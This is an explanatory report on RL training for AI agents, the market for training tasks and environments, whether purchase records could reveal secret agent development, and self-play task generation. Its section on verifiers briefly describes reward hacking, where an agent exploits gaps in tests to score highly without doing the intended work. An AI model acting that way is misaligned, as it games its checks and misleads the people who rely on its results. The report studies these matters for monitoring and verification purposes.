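# AI-generated training tasks and the detection of agent development through purchases

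## How agents are trained and what developers buy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools or software. To fix a broken program, it might search the code, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try something else. A tool-only system does a narrower job, such as translating a document or answering one question, and then stops. Developers turn language models into capable agents largely by having them practise on thousands or even millions of tasks in software built for the purpose. Some developers make this material themselves. Many also buy it from vendors, outside companies that sell tasks, practice software, scoring rules or the labour of experts.

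Purchase records could give warning that an organisation is developing agents. If an organisation says all its systems are tool-only but buys several thousand practice tasks for agents, a monitor has reason to ask why. But language models can now write much of this practice material, and developers that generate their own tasks may need vendors less. How useful purchase records remain depends on what the material does in training, what it costs, and whether anyone other than agent developers would want it.

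### Fixing one bug

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, its attempts receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a version simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The tasks were real bug reports from public code repositories. The model made eight attempts at each bug. Each attempt ran in its own container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, so that edits from one attempt would not corrupt the score of another. The container held the repository as it was before the bug was fixed. The model read the report, and its only tool was a command line, which it could use to search the code, edit files and run programs over many turns. Hidden tests then ran in the same container, and the attempt scored 1 if it passed them and 0 otherwise.

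The next step turns eight scores into a lesson. Luo and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call the open-source standard. It compares each attempt with the average of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and A_i is the attempt's "advantage". Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It then repeats the process with the updated model on the next batch of bugs.

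Over 60 of these steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 11% to about 43%. The average attempt also grew from 13,000 tokens to 33,000 (a token is a word or a piece of one), as the model began to investigate for longer before it edited anything. Nobody had shown it how to do that, and its only feedback was whether the tests passed.

The *environment* is the software world in which the model acts during training, here the container with its repository and command line. The *task* is the instruction to reach an objective in that environment, together with the starting state, here the bug report and the version of the code. The *verifier*, or grader, is the program, model or rule that scores an attempt, here the hidden tests. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines an environment more formally as a partially observable Markov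 decision process, which consists of a set of states the agent cannot see directly, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, the observations the agent receives, and a reward. This definition makes the reward part of the environment, whereas people who buy and sell environments and tasks usually attach it to the task.

People in the industry use the word "environment" even more loosely. In an interview study that the research group Epoch AI published in early 2026, Barber and Denain note that some people use it for a single container with one task in it, and others for a whole collection. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. An invoice for a hundred environments could therefore cover a hundred bugs to fix or a hundred simulated workplaces, which have very different prices.

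Building a good verifier takes work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a thousand repository tasks from the vendor Surge AI, each newly written by an expert. Each task has hidden tests that fail on the original code and pass once the author's reference solution is applied. Other tests pass both before and after, to catch repairs that break something else. Gaps in the tests allow reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what the task's author intended.

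### Why difficulty matters so much

If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage in the formula above is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight fail. In both cases, the developer has paid for eight long attempts without improving the model.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that the verifier accepts. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, then the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success and one failure is

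P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group of attempts is useful for training, which requires both successes and failures. For a hard task with a 5% pass rate, only 34% of groups of eight attempts are useful, compared with 81% of groups of 32. For a task with a 50% pass rate, more than 99% of groups of eight are useful. Hard tasks also let a single lucky attempt dominate the update. When one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with −0.38 for each failure.

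By this arithmetic, the ideal pass rate is one half. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same answer using four different measures of signal. The simplest is the number of success–failure pairs available for comparison. Four passes in eight attempts give 16 pairs, while one pass in eight gives 7. They found the same pattern in bug fixing and in maths problems with a single answer, so a concern with pass rates is not specific to agent training.

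Practitioners accept a much wider range of pass rates than the theory might suggest, particularly for hard tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, since tasks the model cannot solve now become learnable later. The same interviewee thought a developer might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. A task at 0% may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. *QUBRIC* (2026) used a narrower band of 20–50% for tasks graded against written criteria, then retrained on 10–30% and 40–60% for comparison. The 20–50% band did best on two of the three benchmarks and worst on the third, so the exact edges of the band probably matter less than avoiding the extremes.

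Avoiding tasks that are too easy or too hard can mean discarding most of the pool. *LEGO-RL* (2026) tried each coding task four times and kept those the model solved one to three times. The model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, which left about one in seven. A task with a true pass rate of 5% fails all four trials about 81% of the time, so the screening may have discarded some tasks that the model can occasionally solve. Pu and colleagues would keep such tasks and make more attempts. Partial credit is another way to use hard tasks. *T1* (2026) gives each task many separate checks, so an attempt that meets half the requirements scores higher than one that meets none. Pu and colleagues are wary of this because partial credit can reward progress in the wrong direction.

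A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines difficulty relative to the particular model being trained, and a task that suited last year's model may be useless for this year's. Chen and colleagues encountered this in one of their training runs, where an average of 55% of the problems had a 100% pass rate and the average score stayed flat. Developers therefore need a supply of new tasks and have to collect many more than they use. The Beam developers gathered several million from public repositories, vendors and their own generation pipelines, and kept nearly one million.

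### What the material costs

Most of the public price information comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs (the developers of the most advanced models) and "neolabs", a looser term for newer developers such as the coding company Cursor. Nine answered on calls and nine in writing. The sample is small and anonymous, some of the respondents sell the product in question, and they gave impressions of the market rather than financial records. Still, several of them independently named similar figures.

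A single task usually cost $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task could cost $20,000, but rarely did. Environments cost more. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures per quarter, and one neolab researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000. The Information also reports contracts worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It says that individual teams or even individual researchers often sign them, although OpenAI buys through a central data team.

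Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, from May 2026, repeats hearsay that American developers have spent more than $10 million on single environments, over thirty times the highest environment price in the Epoch study. This figure is a poor basis for an estimate. It might describe a large bundle of software and tasks under one name, or prices might have risen.

Then there is the computing power that a developer spends on each task after acquiring it. Barber and Denain give about $2,400, a figure that comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, a price of $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task:

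500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per training run

Using the task five times across research and production runs costs $2,400 in compute. That figure relies on 500,000 tokens, which employees of Mechanize projected for one year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the compute costs $96 per run and $480 over the task's life. Mechanize sells RL tasks, and its employees concluded that developers should pay more for tasks to avoid wasting compute. Their argument seems sound only if cheap tasks really are worse, which the arithmetic does not show.

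What would 5,000 tasks cost? That number is about three times the 1,700 Surge AI tasks in the coding experiment above and a tiny fraction of Beam's final pool.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each | $1 million | $10 million |
| 25 replica applications with 200 tasks each, if priced separately, at $20,000 to $300,000 | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Compute to train on the tasks, at $480 to $2,400 each | $2.4 million | $12 million |

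Exclusivity could greatly increase the cost in the first line. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a task or environment sold to only one customer costs four to five times as much as one sold to several. If the $200 to $2,000 range describes non-exclusive sales, which the interviewees did not specify, then 5,000 exclusive tasks would cost between $4 million and $50 million. A well-funded startup could afford the low end, and even the high end is modest for the largest developers. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

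### What each purchase suggests

A simulated workplace is the purchase that most strongly suggests agent development. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe vendors that copy the interfaces of food-delivery sites and build more elaborate replicas of Slack, Gmail and the sales software Salesforce. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. A system that gives one answer and stops has little use for a working copy of a website. The buyer might only want to test agents, including somebody else's, but one startup employee told Barber and Denain that demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy such an environment once and reuse it for later models, so a monitor could see only one purchase for years of training.

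Finished tasks are more ambiguous evidence of agent development. A maths problem with a checkable answer needs no environment and can train a narrow solver. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes "agentless" training even on bug reports, which look more like agent material. The prompt includes the code that probably needs changing, the model writes its repair in one go, and a second model grades the result because most of the bugs came without a runnable container. A company building a simple code-repair tool could want this data. The training also raised the model's score when it worked as an agent, from 49.8% to 50.8%, though a gain that small may be noise. Containers in which a model can act, and verifiers that inspect the state of the machine afterwards, are much stronger evidence of agent development than the task's subject.

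Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this to RL because large RL systems are hard to build. Whether demonstrations point to agent development depends on their form. A recording of someone clicking through an expense report, or a log of commands and their results, is training material for an agent, but a written solution with an explanation could be used to train an agent or a system that isn't one.

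Purchases of expert hours reveal less about whether a developer is training agents. Kourabi and Patel describe doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks, write expected solutions and sometimes grade the model's output, on contracts that typically last at least three months. A contract may list the profession and the rate without showing whether a doctor spent those hours designing a simulated hospital record system or marking one-paragraph answers to medical questions.

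Grading rubrics, the lists of criteria that a person or model uses to mark an attempt, are even weaker evidence of agent development. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used expert-written rubrics as the reward in training both for agent tasks and for plain instruction following, where the model produces a single response. A monitor also can't infer much from the seller's name. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing mainly sold human-labelled data before they added RL environments, so a payment to one of them could be for almost any kind of language-model training unless the monitor knows what the vendor delivered.

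## Purchases as evidence, and the argument that automation removes it

A procurement signal is evidence of agent training drawn from an organisation's purchases of tasks, environments or expert labour. American banks have long reported payments that look like money laundering, and researchers who study how governments could verify an AI treaty have proposed something similar for AI, though they mostly had chips in mind.

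### What verification researchers propose

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a country that secretly trains AI systems or builds data centres in breach of a treaty. A government could use five of them without the suspected country's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. To gather financial intelligence, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and officials would compare the results with customs data. The precedent is the suspicious activity reports that banks file with the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million.

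Wasil and colleagues note that a treaty might restrict the types of data or the training algorithms a developer uses, as well as the amount of computing. Their proposal would have banks flag purchases of hardware, but it does not mention tasks, environments or expert labour.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also concentrate on chips. They work through three example goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training run, and checking that a country has tested the model it claims to have tested. They prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because few companies are involved in making them. They do not mention purchases of training material in their executive summary, but they write there that international agreements may eventually have to cover post-training, the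 stage after a model has learned from a huge body of general text. RL on agent tasks happens at that stage.

Treating purchases of practice material as a warning sign is therefore an inference from the chip proposals, and it needs three more assumptions. The first is that somebody watching payments can recognise an environment purchase, which is harder than recognising an order for chips. *The $500M Side Door*, in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, points out that officials can count chips as they cross a border, while a dataset is a file. The second assumption is that the buyer wants the material for training agents, rather than for testing them or for some other kind of model. The third is that a developer with something to hide buys from outsiders at all.

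Checks after the sale are also harder. Wasil and colleagues point to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before and after shipment. An inspector can return to a warehouse and count the equipment, but would need to see a customer's training runs to find out what the customer did with 10,000 practice tasks. An inspector with that much access would hardly need the purchase records.

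### What came to light about sales to Chinese laboratories

American vendors have been selling training material to Chinese AI laboratories, and how this became public is the best available test of how visible such purchases are. These sales should be easy to detect because they are legal, the buyers are famous, the sums are large, and American politicians and rival vendors have reasons to expose them.

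Chinese buyers were in the market by 2024, when Scale AI withdrew from a deal with ByteDance on national security grounds. In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. It thought these environments had played a major part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, which had already been released.

People who visited Chinese laboratories put more emphasis on in-house work. The newsletter Interconnect reported after one such trip that China had no full-fledged industry of data vendors comparable to Scale, Surge or Mercor. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on the same subject, addresses whether Chinese laboratories buy their environments from American vendors. It says they found vendors' quality relatively poor and usually preferred to build in-house, and that ByteDance and Alibaba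 had their own annotation teams. That may well be true of most of their environments, but it would have been a poor guide to whether they were buying any from American vendors.

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories were spending about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, or roughly $83 million each on average. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the estimate came from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure was therefore second-hand, and no invoices or accounts supported it. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

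According to the Forbes report, as Roko's Basilisk retells it, Tencent brought a list of requests to a machine learning conference in Seoul, asking for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. The report also said that Mercor was getting about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, and that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor declined to comment, AfterQuery and Surge said that they do not disclose customers, and none of the three denied the sales.

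These details allow a rough check on the $500 million. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. If half of that came in the second quarter, 2% of that quarter's revenue is about $6 million, or about $25 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives $75 million, or 15% of the total. Surge, Turing and others would have to account for the remaining $425 million, and it isn't clear how much would come from each.

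A Chinese estimate is also hard to reconcile with the $500 million total. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of China's own trade in training data, puts the country's core budget for high-end data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or about $140 million to $290 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Perhaps the estimate leaves out foreign vendors, or perhaps much of the $500 million pays for ordinary labelling that Huxiu would not call high-end. A monitor could not tell from these figures how much agent training the money represents, because the total is 1.7 to 3.6 times Huxiu's estimate and the two may not measure the same thing.

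The clearest evidence of what a buyer had purchased came from the newsletter ChinaTalk on 11 November, three months after the Forbes report. ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, though it said the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering RL environments to Alibaba. Forbes had described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but it had not identified the goods. A monitor who knows what was bought can treat an otherwise ambiguous payment as strong evidence of agent training.

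In a guide to its services published on 1 September, Mercor described how specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of Alibaba's models. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the model's success rate on a single try rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. This does not show that Alibaba was the customer, since anyone can download many of the Qwen models and train them further. But it suggests that an important purchase can be small. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, less than 1% of the $500 million that reporters did not quantify until August 2026.

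Much remains unknown, including how many environments the laboratories bought and when. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not show that any of the environments sold were for those fields.

A government might have found these sales much sooner than reporters did, because reporters had no power to demand bank records or contracts. But Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were openly developing agents. The reporting shows that purchases by known agent developers can eventually leak, but not how often a purchase would expose a developer that nobody suspected. Nobody knows how many similar purchases have never come to light, so the Chinese case does not provide a detection rate.

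### Requiring vendors to know their customers

Journalists had to piece together information that the vendors already had. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, proposes that the US government require vendors to collect this information systematically. The proposal is meant to stop sales to China, but part of it would also help detect secret agent development.

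He would build on a Justice Department programme that restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". The programme covers only data about individuals, so most training material falls outside it. Under a new executive order, the department would extend the rules to custom-made AI training services, including expert-written reasoning and RL environments. Vendors could not sell to Chinese developers on an official list. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owns the customer and what it will train with the data. They would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. Datasets and environments open to the general public would be exempt.

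The ownership check addresses the problem that a buyer's name may not show who controls it. OpenAI and Google have sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon blacklist, according to OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026). Those sales were legal, and a vendor that recorded only the customer's name and address might not have known who was behind them. Money can also pass through several firms on the seller's side. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order in China that passed through successive layers of subcontractors, with the workers receiving 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Payments near the bottom of that chain would not show which AI developer had placed the order.

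For detecting agent training, the question about use matters more than the one about ownership. A vendor required to ask what its customer will train would have a written answer, which a monitor could compare with the goods ordered. If a company says it is improving a translation tool but orders 50 replicas of office software, the mismatch is some evidence that it is training an agent, even if nobody inspects its computers.

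Dagher thinks such a rule is enforceable because the market is concentrated. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of it. Data providers also "serve only a handful of well-known customers", unlike an AI company with millions of users. Mercor's accounts are consistent with this, since about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from a handful of model developers. With so few customers, an unfamiliar one placing a large order should stand out.

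The remaining 9% still comes to about $55 million in six months, enough for 14 purchases the size of the 1,928-task set even at the highest usual price. The market also looks less concentrated when one counts sellers instead of revenue. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes a rush of new companies that seem to have no lasting advantage over one another. Anthropic has tried many of them. This ease of entry is an important difference from chips, where a few founders can't set up a rival factory in a year. Some vendors are also outside the United States. Appen, the subject of Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, is Australian and increasingly works for Chinese developers. A rule for American vendors would probably capture most of the spending, but it could easily miss a small order.

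Dagher would also rely on whistleblowers. An existing US law pays bounties of 10% to 30%, from a $300 million pool, to people who report violations of the emergency-powers statute he wants to use. The leading vendors each employ tens of thousands of contractors, so many people could come forward. For one recent evaluation suite, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms with their own files and software. These workers know what the material looks like, although a vendor need not tell them who ordered it. Far fewer people would see an environment written by a model, so automation could weaken whistleblowing as a source of evidence, along with payment records.

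Vendors are not yet required to ask these questions. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors that do business with the US government to stop working for Chinese military-linked companies. Meanwhile, Mercor is planning an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

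### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor does get purchase records and sets up an alarm for suspicious orders. How much an alarm should change the monitor's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the organisation is secretly training agents than if it isn't. The following calculation illustrates this with made-up numbers.

Before looking at any purchases, the monitor thinks there is a 5% chance that an organisation is secretly training agents. Ordinary business sets off the alarm with probability a = 0.1. A tool-only company might buy an environment to test somebody else's agent, for example, or hire doctors through a vendor that also sells environments. Secret agent training adds a purchase that the monitor notices with probability q. If the two causes are independent, a secret developer avoids the alarm only when neither occurs,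 which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore

LR = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)] / a = 1 + q(1 − a)/a

With q = 0.4, the ratio is 1 + 0.4 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.6. The monitor's prior odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An alarm multiplies them by 4.6, giving odds of 0.242, or a probability of about 19%. Without an alarm, the monitor multiplies the prior odds by 1 − q, and the probability falls to 3.1%.

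The table applies the same method to 1,000 organisations, of which 50 are secretly training agents.

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after an alarm | Suspicion after silence | Secret developers flagged, out of 50 | Innocent organisations flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, q = 0.4 | 4.6 | 19% | 3.1% | 23 | 95 |
| a = 0.1, q = 0.2 | 2.8 | 13% | 4.0% | 14 | 95 |
| a = 0.1, q = 0.05 | 1.45 | 7.1% | 4.8% | 7 | 95 |
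| a = 0.02, q = 0.05 | 3.45 | 15% | 4.8% | 3 | 19 |

Even in the top row, about four out of five alarms are false. Such an alarm can justify a closer look but not an accusation. If the monitor then finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability that the alarm is correct rises from 19% to 55%.

When q falls to 0.05, the alarm becomes nearly useless. It flags 7 of the 50 secret developers, but it would have flagged 5 of them for their ordinary business alone. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability that a company is a secret developer only from 5% to 4.8%, so clean purchase records would be almost no evidence that a company builds only tools.

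In the bottom row, innocent buyers have automated too. If tool-only companies also generate their own test material and hire fewer experts, false alarms become rarer. With a = 0.02, the likelihood ratio recovers to 3.45, even though secret developers are no easier to notice than before. The monitor has only 22 organisations to investigate instead of 102, but 47 of the 50 secret developers go unnoticed. The likelihood ratio alone would make this system look almost as good as the one in the top row, which catches about seven times as many secret developers.

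A monitor can also lower a by flagging only purchases of simulated workplaces rather than every payment to Mercor, since fewer innocent purchases would be flagged. But the monitor would then have to know what the vendor delivered, which can be much harder to learn than who paid whom, as the Chinese case shows. It would miss some secret purchases that the broader rule would have caught, so q would fall as well.

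The probability q is the chance that a secret developer buys at all, multiplied by the chance that the monitor notices if it does. The value of 0.4 could come from an 80% chance of buying and a 50% chance of being noticed. If a rule like Dagher's raised the chance of being noticed to 90%, q would be 0.72, and an alarm would raise suspicion to 28%. But if automation had already cut the chance of buying to 10%, even a monitor that noticed every purchase would give q = 0.1, and an alarm would raise suspicion to only 9%. Better reporting rules therefore help a lot only while developers still buy.

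### The argument in five premises

Will they stop? The argument that automation will remove the procurement signal has five premises:

1. Training agents requires tasks, environments and verifiers in large numbers.
2. Language models can produce each of these.
3. Agents trained on the results are good enough for the developer's purposes.
4. Developers will therefore buy less from vendors, and secret developers above all.
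5. Nothing equally visible replaces the purchases.

If all five are true, purchase records will give little warning of secret agent training. The argument can also be partly right. If automation cuts q from 0.4 to 0.2, an alarm still raises suspicion to 13%, so how much buying falls matters at least as much as whether it falls.

The need for large numbers of tasks is the least controversial premise, but "large" covers a wide range. The Beam developers trained on nearly a million tasks, while Mercor's specialists got a sizeable improvement from 1,928. Someone adapting a capable public model to one kind of work might need only a few thousand. A set that small is easier to generate, but it is also cheap enough to buy without attracting much attention, so q was already low and automation removes less evidence.

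Models can replace vendors completely only if they supply every part of a training task. A model might write excellent bug reports and working containers but unreliable tests, and the developer would then still need to buy verifiers or pay experts by the hour to check the tests. Its purchases would be smaller and of a different kind. They might also be harder to interpret, since a contract for expert hours is weaker evidence of agent training than an order for simulated workplaces.

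How good the tasks need to be depends on the developer. A company competing for the top of the benchmarks may pay a great deal for slightly better tasks, while a secret developer might settle for an agent that is a year behind. But generated environments have to meet a minimum standard for any developer, even if they are free, because bad ones can do harm. Auriel Wright, a former Google RL researcher whom Dagher quotes, said that researchers don't want broken environments "because they will make our models worse".

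The inference that developers will buy less because they can generate their own material is probably the weakest step in the argument. Vendors have the same language models as their customers, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on using AI models than on its employees. If automation makes vendors' tasks cheaper or better, developers might buy more of them. They might also generate the routine tasks themselves and spend what they save on the difficult ones. Chinese laboratories already seem to combine the two approaches, building most of their environments in-house while spending heavily with American vendors.

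Secret developers may behave differently, because they have a reason to avoid vendors even when the vendors' material is better. Automation makes this easier, but developers could always avoid vendors by having employees build the environments, as those Chinese laboratories do. Automation matters most for a small organisation that lacks the staff to build thousands of tasks by hand and would otherwise have had to buy them. Whether the largest developers are buying more or less would be weak evidence about such an organisation.

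The last premise compares purchases with whatever replaces them, and purchases are themselves hard to detect. The sales to Chinese laboratories were legal and worth hundreds of millions of dollars, yet outsiders learned about them late and in pieces. A developer that generates its own tasks has to run a capable model many times, either on its own chips or through another company's service, and then run more attempts to find out which tasks are useful. The argument fails if a monitor can detect that computing more easily than a payment to Surge.

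## Models that invent their own problems

The argument's second premise is that language models can produce tasks, environments and verifiers. Self-play is a demanding test of this premise because the model writes all of its own practice problems. One model, or two copies of it, acts as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Programs reached superhuman strength at Go through self-play, but as *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out, the rules of a game fix the legal moves and the objective. A model that makes up maths or programming problems needs another way to check that a problem makes sense and an answer is right.

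### Letting Python supply the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver is given some of these and has to work out the rest.

One program from their training run replaces each number in a list according to a fixed key (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same) and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3 it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In a *deduction* problem, the solver sees the program and the list and has to predict the 4. In an *abduction* problem, it sees the program and the 4 and has to find an input that produces it. The interpreter runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so a list containing only 4 is also correct. In an *induction* problem, the solver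 has to write the program itself. Here the proposer wrote ten inputs and a short description. The solver saw the description and five of the inputs with their outputs, and the other five were hidden tests.

The interpreter checks each problem before the solver sees it. The program has to run without errors and return an output, which must be the same when the interpreter runs it again. It may not use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers, dates and starting other programs. Any problem that passes has a known correct answer, even if the proposer could not have worked it out.

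For deduction and abduction, the proposer reads six earlier problems and tries to write a different one. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs for it. The solver then makes eight attempts at each new problem, which gives an estimate of its difficulty. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

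r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The same model proposes and solves the problems, so a single update trains it to do both. There are three kinds of problem, so proposing and solving them makes six kinds of work, each with different typical rewards. The training program therefore calculates advantages as in the bug-fixing example, but compares each reward only with others for the same kind of work.

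### Letting the model vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes to mark competition maths questions written in English, because Python can't mark them. It trained two copies of a model separately, one as proposer (the "Challenger") and one as solver.

In each round, they first trained the proposer while leaving the solver unchanged. The proposer then wrote 8,000 questions, and the solver answered each one ten times. The most common answer became the official one, whether or not it was correct. They kept a question for training if three to seven of the ten answers matched the official one. Finally, the solver trained on those questions, scoring 1 for the official answer and 0 for any other.

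The proposer's reward depends on v, the share of answers that match the most common one:

r = 1 − 2|v − ½|

The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. A question loses 0.1 for repetition if its wording closely resembles a tenth of the batch. When Huang and colleagues removed this penalty, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

### Two successes in eight

Suppose the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts. Under Absolute Zero, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Under R-Zero, if the correct answer is also the most common one, v is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The table leaves out the repetition penalty and assumes that the R-Zero vote always picks the correct answer.

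| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's average reward is highest for problems with a true pass rate of about 0.26, so the problem in the example is close to ideal. One success in eight attempts earns the largest reward, but problems that hard often produce no successes and earn nothing. For a problem with a true pass rate of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases with no successes. R-Zero's ideal pass rate is one half, which matches the arithmetic for useful groups of attempts.

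In both methods, the proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right, as the bottom row shows. The top row does not always hold for R-Zero, because R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If all eight attempts are wrong but four give the same wrong answer, v is 0.5 and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1. Absolute Zero would give no reward for this problem. If two attempts are right and the other six all make the same mistake, the proposer still gets 0.5, but the official answer is wrong and training makes the correct answer less likely.

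### How much the models improved

Both teams trained small models with publicly available weights. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on three programming benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, and counted the two subjects equally. Huang and colleagues used seven maths benchmarks. Because the tests differ, the table can be used to compare gains within each method, but not to judge which method is better. "3B" means about three billion weights.

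| Method | Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
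| R-Zero | OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 |

The R-Zero abstract gives a gain of 6.5 for the 4B model, slightly less than the results table implies. Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero and less from R-Zero, so these results don't support a general rule about size. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama and the Llama-based OctoThinker gained far less than the Qwen models.

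Absolute Zero's headline result is that its 7B coder model outscored models trained on human-curated problems. It scored 50.4, while the best of the comparison models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to that same model, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. That was still slightly higher than SimpleRL-Zoo, which scored 46.3 after training on 8,500 curated problems.

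Its effect on maths is more impressive. The 7B coder model practised only on invented Python puzzles, yet its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Two models that started from the same point and trained on 22,000 curated programming problems reached 27.5 and 28.5.

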